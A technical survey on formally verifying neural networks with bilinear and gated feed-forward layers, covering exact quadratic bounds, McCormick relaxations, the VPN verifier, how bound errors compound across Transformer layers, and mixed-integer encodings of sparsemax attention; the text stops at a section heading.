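In a gated feed-forward layer, both factors in every product are functions of the layer's input vector. A verifier that relaxes each product separately does not use this shared dependence. If the gate has no activation function, each output of the layer is a quadratic function of the input vector, and a verifier can bound that function as a whole.

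Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced the gated linear unit in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. They started with an LSTM-style gate, which multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh, and dropped the tanh because it shrinks the gradient from layer to layer. This made training faster but also removed the tanh's bounds on the second operand. They tried dropping the sigmoid as well, which gives the bilinear layer they credit to Mnih and Hinton (2007). On a corpus of news text, a linear model reached a perplexity of 115 and a bilinear one 61, and adding the sigmoid lowered perplexity by about another 20 points.

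In Shazeer's Transformers, the bilinear layer reached a log-perplexity of 1.648, better than the sigmoid version's 1.663 and only 0.012 worse than SwiGLU's. Leaving out the activation would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but current models include it.

### The matrix behind each output

Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the weight vectors that produce the two operands of hidden unit $a$, and let $p_a$ be the weight from that unit to one output. Without an activation, the output is

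$$\sum_a p_a\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top B x, \qquad B = \tfrac12 \sum_a p_a\,\big(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\big).$$

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use this form to study what a trained layer computes. $B$ can be symmetric because the antisymmetric part of a matrix contributes nothing when the same $x$ multiplies it on both sides. Appending a constant 1 to $x$ accounts for biases. The difference between two outputs has the same form, so if the outputs are the class scores, a single matrix represents the margin between two classes.

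Forming $B$ adds up the hidden units before any relaxation takes place. If two units partly cancel, the cancelled part never enters the bound.

### The exact maximum over a ball

Suppose $x = x_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ has Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. With $b = Bx_0$, the output is

$$x_0^\top B x_0 + 2\,b^\top\delta + \delta^\top B\,\delta.$$

Maximizing this over the ball is a trust-region problem, named after optimization methods that solve one at every step. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $B$, $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest of them and $e_i$ the corresponding unit eigenvectors. The maximum is

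$$x_0^\top B x_0 + \inf_{\mu > \max(0,\,\lambda_{\max})} \Big[\mu\,\epsilon^2 + \sum_i \frac{(e_i^\top b)^2}{\mu - \lambda_i}\Big].$$

Every allowed $\mu$ gives a valid upper bound, because the term $\mu(\epsilon^2 - \lVert\delta\rVert^2)$ is never negative inside the ball and so adding it never lowers the function. The sum is concave in $\delta$, and its maximum is the bracket plus the constant. With the best $\mu$, the bound equals the true maximum over the ball by the S-lemma, which Ataei cites for quadratic objectives over a single ball. Computing the bound takes one eigenvalue decomposition and a search over a single number, which together run in polynomial time.

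In a Transformer, the normalized vector that layer normalization computes before applying its trained gain and bias lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries. If we absorb the gain and bias into $B$, this ball contains every possible input to the layer, so the formula bounds the layer's output for any text. This bound will usually be far too loose to certify one small perturbation.

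The exact answer covers only one layer. The layer's set of possible outputs is generally not a ball, so verifying the next layer again requires a relaxation.

### Why a box is harder

Over a box, the same maximization is NP-hard in general. Take any graph with a variable $x_i$ in $[-1, 1]$ for each node, and build a bilinear layer with one hidden unit per edge. Both operands of the unit for the edge between $i$ and $j$ equal $x_i - x_j$, and every output weight is 1. The output is

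$$\sum_{\text{edges}} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every variable is $-1$ or $1$. An edge contributes 4 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore four times the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two groups, and finding that number is NP-hard.

If $B$ has no positive eigenvalue, the output is concave and standard methods can still find its maximum. A verifier can also bound the output by enclosing the box in a ball and using the exact formula for the ball, but a box of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions needs a ball of radius $\epsilon\sqrt d$. When the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue lies along a coordinate axis, this can overestimate the quadratic part by a factor of $d$.

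### An example of cancellation between units

Consider a layer with two hidden units and the output

$$f = (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) - x_1 \cdot x_1$$

for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. The two squares of $x_1$ cancel and leave $f = -x_2^2$, whose range is $[-1, 0]$.

Separate McCormick envelopes give $[-5, 5]$. The operands of the first product both lie in $[-2, 2]$, and its four inequalities become

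$$4|x_1| - 4 \;\le\; z_1 \;\le\; 4 - 4|x_2|.$$

For the second product, they give $2|x_1| - 1 \le z_2 \le 1$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, a solver can set $z_1 = 4$ and $z_2 = -1$, or $z_1 = -4$ and $z_2 = 1$. It does no better than interval arithmetic, even though it can use every linear relation between the operands and the inputs.

| Method | Range for $f$ |
|---|---|
| Separate McCormick envelopes | [−5, 5] |
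| The same, with $x_1 \cdot x_1$ bounded as a square | [−5, 4] |
| Zonotope, pairs expanded within each product | [−2, 1] |
| Exact formula on the enclosing ball | [−2, 0] |
| Zonotope, pairs added up over both products first | [−1, 0] |
| True range | [−1, 0] |

Treating the square correctly removes the error from inputs shared within one product, but this accounts for only 1 of the total error of 5 in the upper bound. The rest comes from the first product and the missing cancellation. Both rows that sum the units before bounding reflect that $B$ has a single nonzero entry, $-1$, in the position of $x_2^2$.

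### Verified polynomial networks

The closest published work on verifying bilinear layers concerns polynomial networks, which are image classifiers that use products in place of activation functions. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier for them called VPN. A polynomial network of degree 2 computes $(W_2^\top z) \odot (W_1^\top z) + W_1^\top z$, where $z$ is the image, and then applies a linear map. This is a bilinear layer in which one operand has a bias of 1.

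VPN bounds the whole margin $g(z)$ at once. On a box with limits $l_i$ and $u_i$, it adds a bowl-shaped term:

$$g_\alpha(z) = g(z) + \alpha \sum_i (z_i - l_i)(z_i - u_i).$$

The added term is zero at the corners and negative inside, so $g_\alpha$ never exceeds $g$. If $\alpha$ is at least half the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), $g_\alpha$ is convex, and gradient descent finds its minimum. VPN sets $\alpha$ to half the largest absolute eigenvalue, which is always enough but sometimes more than necessary. If the bound is inconclusive, VPN splits the widest input interval in half and repeats the computation on both parts.

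For $f$ in the example, this choice gives $\alpha = 1$ and the range $[-2, 2]$. A second version uses a separate $\alpha_i$ for each input, computed from the rows of the Hessian, and gives exactly $[-1, 0]$. On trained networks of degree below 5, however, the single $\alpha$ gave tighter bounds for small perturbations, probably because the second version sums absolute values along each row, and in a dense matrix these sums can far exceed the largest eigenvalue.

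VPN only needs to multiply the Hessian by vectors, which it does through the layer's weight matrices, so it never stores the Hessian itself. For images in the STL10 dataset, which have 27,648 input values each, the Hessian would have about 764 million entries.

The table gives the percentage of images that the verifier certified with each of three bounding methods. DeepT-Fast is the faster version of the zonotope verifier DeepT. The "attack limit" column gives the percentage of images for which an attack failed to cause a misclassification, which no sound verifier can exceed.

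| Network | Perturbation | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Attack limit | Seconds, VPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 69 |
| CIFAR10, degree 2 | 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 89 |
| CIFAR10, degree 4 | 2/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 224 |
| STL10, degree 4 | 1/255 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 2,481 |

Interval bounds certified no image in any test. VPN came within about two points of the limit in three of the four rows. DeepT-Fast was far faster, taking 26 seconds on STL10.

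Abad Rocamora and colleagues also gave the quadratic form to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, for networks with 16 hidden units. On CIFAR10 with a perturbation of 1/255, both methods reached the same verdicts, but VPN took 1 second and Gurobi took 250. On STL10, Gurobi ran out of memory. Part of this difference arises because they gave Gurobi the full matrix over all pixels, although 16 hidden units contain only 16 products. On MNIST with the largest perturbation, 0.06, VPN left 16 of 961 images undecided, while Gurobi decided all of them.

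VPN's soundness depends on running two iterative computations to convergence. Gradient descent approaches the minimum of $g_\alpha$ from above, and the power method approaches the largest absolute eigenvalue from below. Stopping either early can therefore make the bound too optimistic.

Depth is the main obstacle to using this approach on language models. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree, so three layers give degree 8, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that VPN does not scale to high degrees.

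### Few eigenvectors in trained layers

Trained bilinear layers may be easier to bound than arbitrary ones, because their matrices often have only a few large eigenvalues. In the eigenvectors of $B$, the output is a weighted sum of squares,

$$x^\top B x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i^\top x)^2,$$

with no products of different variables. A verifier could bound the $r$ terms with the largest $|\lambda_i|$ carefully and allow $|\lambda_{r+1}|\,\lVert x\rVert^2$ for all the others together.

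Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit in an MNIST model were noticeably large. Keeping just a handful reduced accuracy by 0.01%. In language models with up to 16 layers, they approximated features read from a layer's output using a single eigenvector, and these approximations had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the features. A correlation on sampled text does not bound the error, since the discarded terms may add up on some other input. Pearce and colleagues mention provable bounds on a layer's outputs as a possible use of their method but do not compute any.

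### What the activation changes

With an activation $g$, a hidden unit computes $g(a)\,b$, where $a = w^\top x$ and $b = v^\top x$. The output is no longer quadratic in $x$, and how this affects the bounds depends on the gate.

A sigmoid gate gives the surface $\sigma(a)\,b$, which also arises when an LSTM multiplies its forget gate by the cell state, so the planes that LSTM verifiers use apply unchanged. With a ReLU gate, the layer is quadratic once the verifier has fixed the sign of every gate, and $B$ is summed over the active units only. But the fixed signs add linear constraints to the input region, so the exact formula for a ball no longer applies.

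Swish and GELU are not monotone. Each falls to a minimum and then rises. The minimum is about $-0.278$ near $t = -1.28$ for Swish and about $-0.170$ near $t = -0.75$ for GELU. Interval bound propagation usually evaluates an activation only at the two ends of the interval, which is unsound for these functions. For $a$ in $[-3, -0.5]$, the end values of Swish are $-0.142$ and $-0.189$. If $b = 10$, this rule gives a lower bound of $-1.89$ for the product $b\,\mathrm{Swish}(a)$, but the product can be as low as $-2.78$. A sound rule must also include the activation's minimum whenever the interval contains the point where it occurs.

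This is easy to get wrong in code. LeanDojo's *GELU Operator Bounds*, which documents rules for bounding GELU, warns that the rules rely on sampled endpoints and an estimated turning point and have no unconditional proof. It places the function's "small bump" near $-1.5$, about twice as far from zero as the actual minimum.

Swish and GELU are also unbounded above, so the error depends on the intervals already computed for $a$ and $b$. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, notes that the derivatives of SwiGLU are likewise bounded only on bounded regions.

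The next table shows the largest error of the McCormick envelope for one hidden unit when the interval of $b$ has width 2.

| Interval of $a$ | No activation | Sigmoid | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−6, −4] | 1 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.029 |
| [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| [4, 6] | 1 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

A Swish gate adds little error only when it is nearly shut, whereas a sigmoid gate also adds little when it is fully open. An open SwiGLU unit has about the same error as a unit of the bilinear layer.

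The identity $\mathrm{Swish}(t) = t + \mathrm{Swish}(-t)$ could reduce this error by splitting the unit into $ab + \mathrm{Swish}(-a)\,b$. For $a$ in $[4, 6]$, the second term has an envelope error of only 0.029, and the verifier can add $ab$ to $B$ along with the matching products from all other open units. GELU satisfies the same identity. No published verifier appears to use this identity.

#### Lines and planes for a Swish gate

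Linear bound propagation can first bound the gate by lines. Swish is convex between about $-2.4$ and $2.4$, so a chord bounds it from above there and a tangent from below. It is concave outside that range, so an interval that extends past either point needs a more careful construction. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) finds valid lines with Lipschitz optimization, which relies on a limit on the function's slope. One of its test functions is LiSHT, $t\tanh(t)$, which is Swish up to scaling and an added line, since $\mathrm{Swish}(t) = t/2 + \mathrm{LiSHT}(t/2)$. In an ablation on MNIST, letting the lines take any slope that the function takes on the interval significantly reduced the number of verified properties, and LiSHT was among the functions with the largest drop.

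Prover's method for LSTMs, which shifts a fitted plane by its smallest gap to the surface, would also work on $\mathrm{Swish}(a)\,b$. As with $\sigma(a)\,b$, the smallest gap lies on one of the two edges where $b$ is at its lower or upper bound. On each edge, the verifier solves $\mathrm{Swish}'(a) = A/b$, where $A$ is the plane's slope in $a$. Unlike the equation for the sigmoid, this one is not quadratic, but it has at most two solutions, which a numerical search can enclose.

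### Support in existing verifiers

Literature searches found no verifier tested on a network with GLU, GEGLU or SwiGLU layers. Work on verifying Transformers has concentrated on attention. Liu and colleagues, for example, take their relaxations for the other layers from earlier verifiers. Ataei tests attention certificates on GPT-2, whose feed-forward layers apply GELU between two linear maps and contain no products of variables.

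A user could in principle assemble a SwiGLU layer from operations that existing tools support, namely a sigmoid and two multiplications. GenBaB, the 2025 branch-and-bound verifier by Shi and colleagues, handles both operations as well as GELU, and its tests include LSTMs and vision Transformers. auto_LiRPA, a library that derives linear bounds automatically from a network's computation, lists GenBaB among its algorithms. But if the first multiplication, $t \cdot \sigma(t)$, is bounded as a product of separate operands, the bounds ignore that both depend on $t$. For $t$ in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic then gives $[-0.73, 0.73]$ instead of the true range, $[-0.27, 0.73]$. A dedicated rule for Swish, the function $t \cdot \sigma(t)$, avoids this extra width, and auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains how users can add one.

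## How the error grows from layer to layer

The error formulas for a single product treat the operands' intervals as given. In a network, a verifier computes these intervals from the bounds of earlier layers, so an error in one layer widens the box over which it relaxes the next product. Ryou and colleagues note that the precision of each nonlinear relaxation depends on how tight its input intervals are. A small loss of precision in each layer can therefore become a large one in a deep network.

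### What one product adds

Let $x = x_0 + \delta$ with $|\delta| \le a$, and $y = y_0 + \eta$ with $|\eta| \le b$. Then

$$xy = x_0 y_0 + x_0\eta + y_0\delta + \delta\eta.$$

With interval arithmetic, the product can differ from $x_0y_0$ by up to $|x_0|b + |y_0|a + ab$. For operands $3 \pm 0.1$ and $2 \pm 0.1$, this bound is $0.3 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.51$.

Linear bounds carry $x_0\eta + y_0\delta$ forward as a linear function, which later terms can still cancel. With the equal mixture of McCormick's planes, only $\delta\eta$ becomes an error, of size $ab$, or 0.01 in this example. If earlier relaxations have already left errors $e_x$ and $e_y$ in the operands, the error after the product is at most

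$$|x_0|\,e_y + |y_0|\,e_x + ab,$$

where $a$ and $b$ include the old errors. The product thus multiplies each old error by the size of the other operand and adds a new error that is quadratic in the radii.

In an attention score with 64 query and key entries of radius $r$, the new error is $8r^2$, so raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the error from 0.02 to 2.

### A chain of products

The bounds can behave differently over several layers when the step $z \to z(2-z)$ is repeated. If $z = 1 + e$, the step gives $(1+e)(1-e) = 1 - e^2$. Starting from $[1-r,\,1+r]$, the true ranges are therefore $[1-r^2,\,1]$, $[1-r^4,\,1]$ and so on, which shrink towards 1 if $r$ is below 1.

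Interval arithmetic treats $z$ and $2-z$ as unrelated, so as long as the interval $[l, u]$ stays between 0 and 2, the next layer's interval is $[l(2-u),\,u(2-l)]$, exactly twice as wide.

McCormick's planes give much tighter bounds if the verifier uses the fact that the second operand is 2 minus the first. Both operands equal 1 at the centre, so the linear part is $z + (2-z) - 1 = 1$, which does not depend on $z$. The remaining error gives the interval $1 \pm r^2$. The table shows the widths for $r = 0.1$.

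| Step | True range | Interval arithmetic | Planes with linked operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 1.6 | 0.00000002 |

When the radius of the linked bounds starts at $r = 1.5$, it instead grows rapidly, to 2.25, 5.06 and then 25.6. The true range also grows rapidly and is half as wide as the bounds at every step, so the relaxation is not the main cause.

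The relaxed bounds can also grow rapidly while the true range shrinks. The interval $1 \pm r^2$ requires either both upper planes or their equal mixture. If the verifier instead uses the single pair of planes that Shi and colleagues chose for attention, with $z$ as the first operand, and starts from $r = 0.5$, the width stays at 1 for two steps, then reaches 1.7 after five steps, 8.3 after seven and 68 after eight. With the equal mixture, the width falls below 0.01 after three steps. Both choices have the same average gap over a box, but the single pair makes the bounds shrink only if $r$ is below about 0.49, while the mixture does so for any $r$ below 1.

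### Gain and threshold

A simple model captures both kinds of behaviour. Suppose each layer turns a radius $\rho$ into

$$g\rho + k\rho^2,$$

where the gain $g$ describes how the layer scales existing uncertainty and $k$ how much new error its products add. If $g$ is below 1, the radius shrinks from layer to layer as long as it starts below $(1-g)/k$, and grows without limit if it starts above. If $g$ is 1 or more, it grows from any starting point. The linked planes in the chain have $g = 0$ and $k = 1$, which gives the threshold of 1. Interval arithmetic has $g = 2$ for the same chain, because it adds the effects of the two operands instead of letting them cancel.

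To prove a property, the verifier must keep the final radius below some limit. Under this model, when $g$ exceeds 1 and the radii are small, each additional layer divides the permitted input radius by about $g$. A certified radius that falls by a roughly constant factor per layer is therefore a sign of a gain above 1.

### Measured decay in Transformers

Shi and colleagues measured this decay on Transformers with one, two and three layers. The next table gives certified radii in Euclidean distance for a change to the most sensitive word, averaged over ten sentences. The upper limit is the distance to the closest word that changes the prediction, found by trying every word in the vocabulary.

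| Dataset | Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Upper limit | Linear bounds as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.384 | 0.695 | 55% |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.116 | 0.773 | 15% |
| Yelp | 3 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 | 0.826 | 5% |
| SST | 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.418 | 0.560 | 75% |
| SST | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.305 | 0.520 | 59% |
| SST | 3 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.169 | 0.497 | 34% |

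With linear bounds, each additional layer divides the radius by about 3 on Yelp and by 1.4 to 1.8 on SST. With intervals, each layer divides it by 300 to 1,000. The upper limit barely changes, so there is no sign that deeper models are much easier to fool. They still could be, because a smaller change to the embedding that matches no word might also change the prediction. The model at each depth was trained separately, so some of the differences between rows may come from training.

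The interval bounds probably collapse mainly because of the weight matrices, not the products. Interval propagation multiplies radii by the absolute values of the weights. In a row of 256 random weights with Euclidean length 1, the absolute values add up to about 13, so three matrices with such rows, applied in sequence, multiply the radius by about 2,000. A Transformer layer contains several weight matrices in sequence, so they can explain a factor of this size without any products of variables.

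The loss also depends on the distance measure used for the perturbation. When distance is the sum of absolute changes, the linear bounds reach only 1% of the upper limit on the three-layer Yelp model. Interval propagation gives the same radii for every distance measure in the paper, because it encloses each ball of radius $\epsilon$ in the same box.

Shi and colleagues consider the gap to the upper limit reasonable because in earlier work on feed-forward networks the upper limit was around ten times the certified radius. Their ratios on SST are within that range even at three layers. On the three-layer Yelp model, the upper limit is about 20 times the certified radius when measured by Euclidean distance and 73 times when measured by the sum of absolute changes.

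Changing two words instead of one lowers the radii but hardly affects how fast they fall with depth. With two words changed, the radii on Yelp are 0.242, 0.060 and 0.023 for one, two and three layers, and those on SST are 0.212, 0.145 and 0.081. Shi and colleagues did not try to verify large pretrained models such as BERT because they considered such models too hard to bound tightly with the methods of 2020.

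### Why better planes help more in deeper models

If errors compound, a tighter product relaxation should matter more as depth increases. The 2026 results of Liu and colleagues fit this prediction. Their verifier, BuFFeT, mixes McCormick's planes and has an optimized and a rule-based version. On one-layer models, both versions certified about the same radii as the older planes on SST and slightly larger ones on Yelp. On six-layer models, the largest gain on a single task was a factor of 3.6 for the optimized version and 1.8 for the rule-based one. On the four-layer TinyBERT, the gain reached about 2.7.

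These are the best individual tasks, so the typical gain is smaller. Even so, the improvement per layer need not be large, because a radius that is 24% larger per layer becomes 3.6 times as large after six layers. The new error in a product is also quadratic in the radii, so halving the radii of both operands in one layer cuts the new error in the next layer's products to a quarter.

The same effect may explain why BuFFeT's optimized planes improved the margin by only about 0.5% in the test at a fixed radius. If that radius is small, the products add little error, so better planes can't remove much. The choice of planes matters most near the largest radius the verifier can certify, where the quadratic term is no longer small.

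The zonotopes of Bonaert and colleagues increased average certified radii by a factor of 28, and compounding may also account for part of this increase. An advantage of 75% per layer would reach that factor in six layers. But their verifier also treats the softmax differently, and the overall factor doesn't show how the advantage depends on depth.

### Decay over time steps

Recurrent networks apply the same cell at every time step, so errors can compound over a sequence as they do over layers. The next table converts the published radii into an average percentage loss per time step or layer, assuming the percentage is constant.

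| Network and verifier | Range | Total reduction | Loss per step or layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN on image slices, POPQORN | 4 to 14 steps | 2.3 times | 8% |
| LSTM on image slices, POPQORN | 4 to 14 steps | 2.0 times | 7% |
| LSTM on pen strokes, POPQORN | 1 to 7 steps | 2.8 times | 16% |
| LSTM on pen strokes, Cert-RNN, surface directly | 1 to 7 steps | 3.3 times | 18% |
| LSTM on pen strokes, Cert-RNN, curves first | 1 to 7 steps | 4.3 times | 21% |
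| Transformer on SST, linear bounds | 1 to 3 layers | 2.5 times | 36% |
| Transformer on Yelp, linear bounds | 1 to 3 layers | 9.1 times | 67% |

Du and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Cert-RNN shows the effect of the product relaxation most clearly. Bounding the curves first loses 21% of the radius per step, and bounding the surface directly loses 18%. Because of this small difference per step, the advantage of direct bounding grows with the number of steps.

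In these tests, a time step causes a smaller loss than a Transformer layer. One likely reason is that a layer contains more operations in sequence, including several weight matrices and a softmax. Another is that the tanh and the sigmoid limit the error's growth. If the verifier enforces their limits, a cell's output interval cannot be wider than 2, whereas attention scores have no such limit. The plain RNN also has a tanh at every step, which is consistent with its similar loss of 8%.

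The rates for image slices and pen strokes are not directly comparable, because every pixel could change in the image tests but only one time step could change in the pen-stroke tests. Splitting the same image into more steps also left fewer pixels in each step.

### Residual sums

A Transformer adds the input of each attention or feed-forward block to the block's output, which gives $x + F(x)$. This residual sum affects intervals and linear bounds differently. With intervals, the radius of the sum is the radius of $x$ plus the radius of $F(x)$, even if $F(x)$ cancels part of $x$.

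The chain from earlier is an example, since $z(2-z) = z + z(1-z)$. In this form, interval arithmetic gives $1 \pm (2r + r^2)$. Linear bounds still give $1 \pm r^2$, because the slope of $-1$ at the centre of the block $z(1-z)$ cancels the slope of 1 from the residual connection.

Errors that a relaxation has already introduced are harder to remove. The residual connection passes them on at full size, and the block can add a scaled copy. If the block multiplies an error by at most $g$, the sum of the block's input and output multiplies it by up to $1 + g$. A Transformer layer contains two such sums, so with $g = 0.5$ in both blocks, the error can grow by a factor of 2.25 per layer, or about 130 over six layers. Without the residual connections, the same blocks would reduce the error to at most a quarter of its size in each layer.

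### Layer normalization

Layer normalization keeps values from growing in the network, but relaxing its division by the standard deviation can make a verifier's bounds much wider. This happens when the linear lower bounds on the squared deviations from the mean reach 0, as they do for any deviation that can be positive or negative.

The lower bound can also reach 0 when the deviation is always positive. Suppose an entry's deviation lies in $[l, u]$ with $l > 0$. A tangent to the square at $d$ has the value $d(2l - d)$ at the lower end, which is non-negative only if $d \le 2l$. The midpoint satisfies this only if $u \le 3l$. For larger $u$, the verifier can use the tangent at $2l$, which falls to 0 at $l$. For the borderline interval $[0.5, 1.5]$, the midpoint is exactly $2l$, so the linear lower bound reaches 0 although the square never falls below 0.25. If this happens for many entries at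 once, the upper bound on the reciprocal of the standard deviation becomes very large, and the reciprocal multiplies any errors already in the vector.

Shi and colleagues tested models with and without the division. The table gives average certified radii in Euclidean distance, with the share of the upper limit in brackets.

| Dataset | Layers | Standard normalization | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
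| Yelp | 1 | 0.019 (0.13%) | 0.483 (48%) |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.002 (0.016%) | 0.149 (14%) |
| SST | 1 | 0.013 (0.082%) | 0.454 (69%) |
| SST | 2 | 0.003 (0.017%) | 0.315 (50%) |

The shares are the better comparison because the upper limits are about 15 for the standard models and about 1 or less for the others. On Yelp, adding a second layer reduces the share by a factor of 8 with standard normalization and 3.4 without the division. On SST, the factors are about 5 and 1.4. The division therefore loosens the bounds of a single layer and also makes them loosen faster as layers are added.

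Removing normalization altogether gave results similar to removing only the division, with average radii of 0.447 and 0.154 on Yelp. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it adds no relaxation error of its own. Standard Transformers would probably be much harder to certify than the models in the earlier depth comparisons, which all lack the division.

### Training that keeps the bounds small

All these measurements are for networks that were not trained to have tight bounds. A training program can include the bounds by computing them for each example at a chosen perturbation radius and adjusting the weights to increase the lowest margin they allow. Shi and colleagues cite two papers from 2019 that trained convolutional networks and LSTMs for text with interval bounds. Such training usually starts with a radius near zero and increases it gradually, because at the full radius the bounds of an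 untrained deep network can be too wide to guide the training.

Training can tighten the bounds without changing what the network computes. For example, a layer that computes $3u - 2u$ from two copies of $u$ has the same output as one that passes $u$ on, but interval arithmetic multiplies the radius by 5 in the first layer and by 1 in the second.

Products offer similar freedom. Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries $(t, t)$ and keys $(s, -s)$, with $s$ and $t$ in $[-r, r]$. The score before scaling is always $ts - ts = 0$, but relaxing the two products separately adds an error of $2r^2$. Rotating the queries and keys by 45 degrees leaves every score unchanged and turns them into $(0, \sqrt2\,t)$ and $(\sqrt2\,s, 0)$. Each product now has one operand that is always zero, so the error disappears. Doubling the queries and halving the keys does not reduce the error, because every term in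 $|x_0|b + |y_0|a + ab$ stays the same.

When no such change of coordinates is available, training has to make the queries and keys respond less to the input, which may reduce accuracy. In an LSTM, training can also push gates towards fully open or fully shut, where their intervals are narrow.

With a residual connection, training with interval bounds cannot make the radius of $x + F(x)$ smaller than that of $x$, however small it makes the radius of $F(x)$. Even without the division by the standard deviation, layer normalization multiplies by a trained gain. A small gain can reduce the interval radius between blocks, but it scales down the signal by the same factor. Linear bounds can give $x + F(x)$ a smaller radius than $x$, because the block's slope can cancel part of the residual connection's slope.

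## Exact encodings as nonconvex quadratic programs, from 2022

The bounding methods replace each product with looser constraints, and the resulting imprecision grows from layer to layer. An exact encoding keeps every equation $z = xy$ and uses a general-purpose optimization solver to search for the worst case. This takes a lot of running time, and the tests from 2022 and 2026 used only very small attention networks.

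### One attention head as an optimization problem

Suppose $n$ tokens vary within a set $C$. The entries of the queries $q_i$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ are then linear functions of the input. To find the worst case of one head, a solver minimizes a linear function of the outputs $o_i$ subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a} q_{ia}\,k_{ja}, \\
(a_{i1}, \dots, a_{in}) &= N(s_{i1}, \dots, s_{in}), \\
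o_{ib} &= \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_{jb},
\end{aligned}$$

where $N$ is the normalization that turns scores into attention weights.

The first and third lines are quadratic equations. With 16 tokens and keys of dimension 64, there are $16 \times 16$ scores with 64 products each, or 16,384 products. With values of dimension 64, there are $16 \times 64$ output entries with 16 products each, another 16,384. Grouping the products by score and output entry gives only 1,280 equations, but a solver that relaxes each product separately must still handle all 32,768.

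These counts assume that every token varies. A product with a constant factor is linear, so fixing some of the tokens can make the problem much smaller.

### Why sparsemax fits and softmax does not

The softmax contains a division and an exponential. The division fits into a quadratic program as another product constraint. If $E_j = e^{s_j}$ and $S$ is the sum of all $E_j$, the weight $a_j$ of token $j$ satisfies $a_j S = E_j$.

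A quadratic program can only approximate the exponential. A finite set of quadratic equations and inequalities can only describe curves whose pieces each satisfy a polynomial equation, even with extra continuous or binary variables, and the exponential satisfies no polynomial equation on any interval.

Sparsemax is an alternative normalization that avoids the exponential. It returns the point closest to the score vector among all vectors of non-negative weights that sum to one. For scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the weights are

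$$p_i = \max(u_i - \tau,\, 0),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes them sum to one. The scores $1$, $0.6$ and $-0.5$ give $\tau = 0.3$ and the weights $0.7$, $0.3$ and $0$, whereas softmax gives about $0.53$, $0.35$ and $0.12$. As long as the same tokens have positive weight, $\tau$ and the weights are linear in the scores. Sparsemax is therefore piecewise linear, and binary variables can select the piece, as they do for a ReLU.

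Fixing every binary variable turns a ReLU network into a linear program, but it turns sparsemax attention into a nonconvex quadratic program, because the query-key and weight-value products remain.

### A sparsemax encoding with binary variables

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, used sparsemax to encode a small Transformer exactly. The encoding is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which combines binary variables with quadratic constraints. They solve it to find the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it.

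The encoding follows the usual algorithm for computing sparsemax. A matrix $P$ of binary variables, with a single 1 in each row and column, sorts the scores into $\hat u = Pu$ with $\hat u_1 \ge \hat u_2 \ge \dots \ge \hat u_n$. The $k$-th largest score receives positive weight exactly when

$$\rho_k = 1 + k\,\hat u_k - \sum_{j \le k} \hat u_j$$

is positive. A binary variable $\zeta_k$ records whether this is so, through the two constraints

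$$\rho_k \le M_k^+\,\zeta_k, \qquad -\rho_k + \eta \le M_k^-\,(1 - \zeta_k).$$

This is the big-M method, in which each constant $M$ must be large enough to switch its constraint off when it should not apply, but a larger constant than necessary loosens the relaxation. Liao and colleagues prove that $M_k^+ = 1$ is the smallest valid choice and compute $M_k^-$ from the range of the scores. The sum of the $\zeta_k$ is the number of tokens with positive weight. One more quadratic constraint multiplies this sum by $\tau$, which avoids dividing by the sum.

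The small constant $\eta$, for example $10^{-6}$, makes the encoding exclude some inputs. The constraints require $\rho_k \le 0$ if $\zeta_k = 0$ and $\rho_k \ge \eta$ if $\zeta_k = 1$, so no input with $\rho_k$ strictly between 0 and $\eta$ satisfies them. Strictly speaking, a proof does not cover these thin slices of the input set. Setting $\eta = 0$ would include them, and the overlap at $\rho_k = 0$ would be harmless because both values of $\zeta_k$ give the same weights there.

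Sorting is not necessary either. Only one set of weights satisfies $p_i = \max(u_i - \tau, 0)$ and sums to one, so a solver could use these equations directly, with one binary variable per token. For ten tokens, each row of scores would need 10 binary variables instead of 110. The network that Liao and colleagues tested has two heads with ten rows each, so the total would fall from 2,200 to 200, though fewer binary variables do not guarantee a faster solve.

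#### The network and the running times

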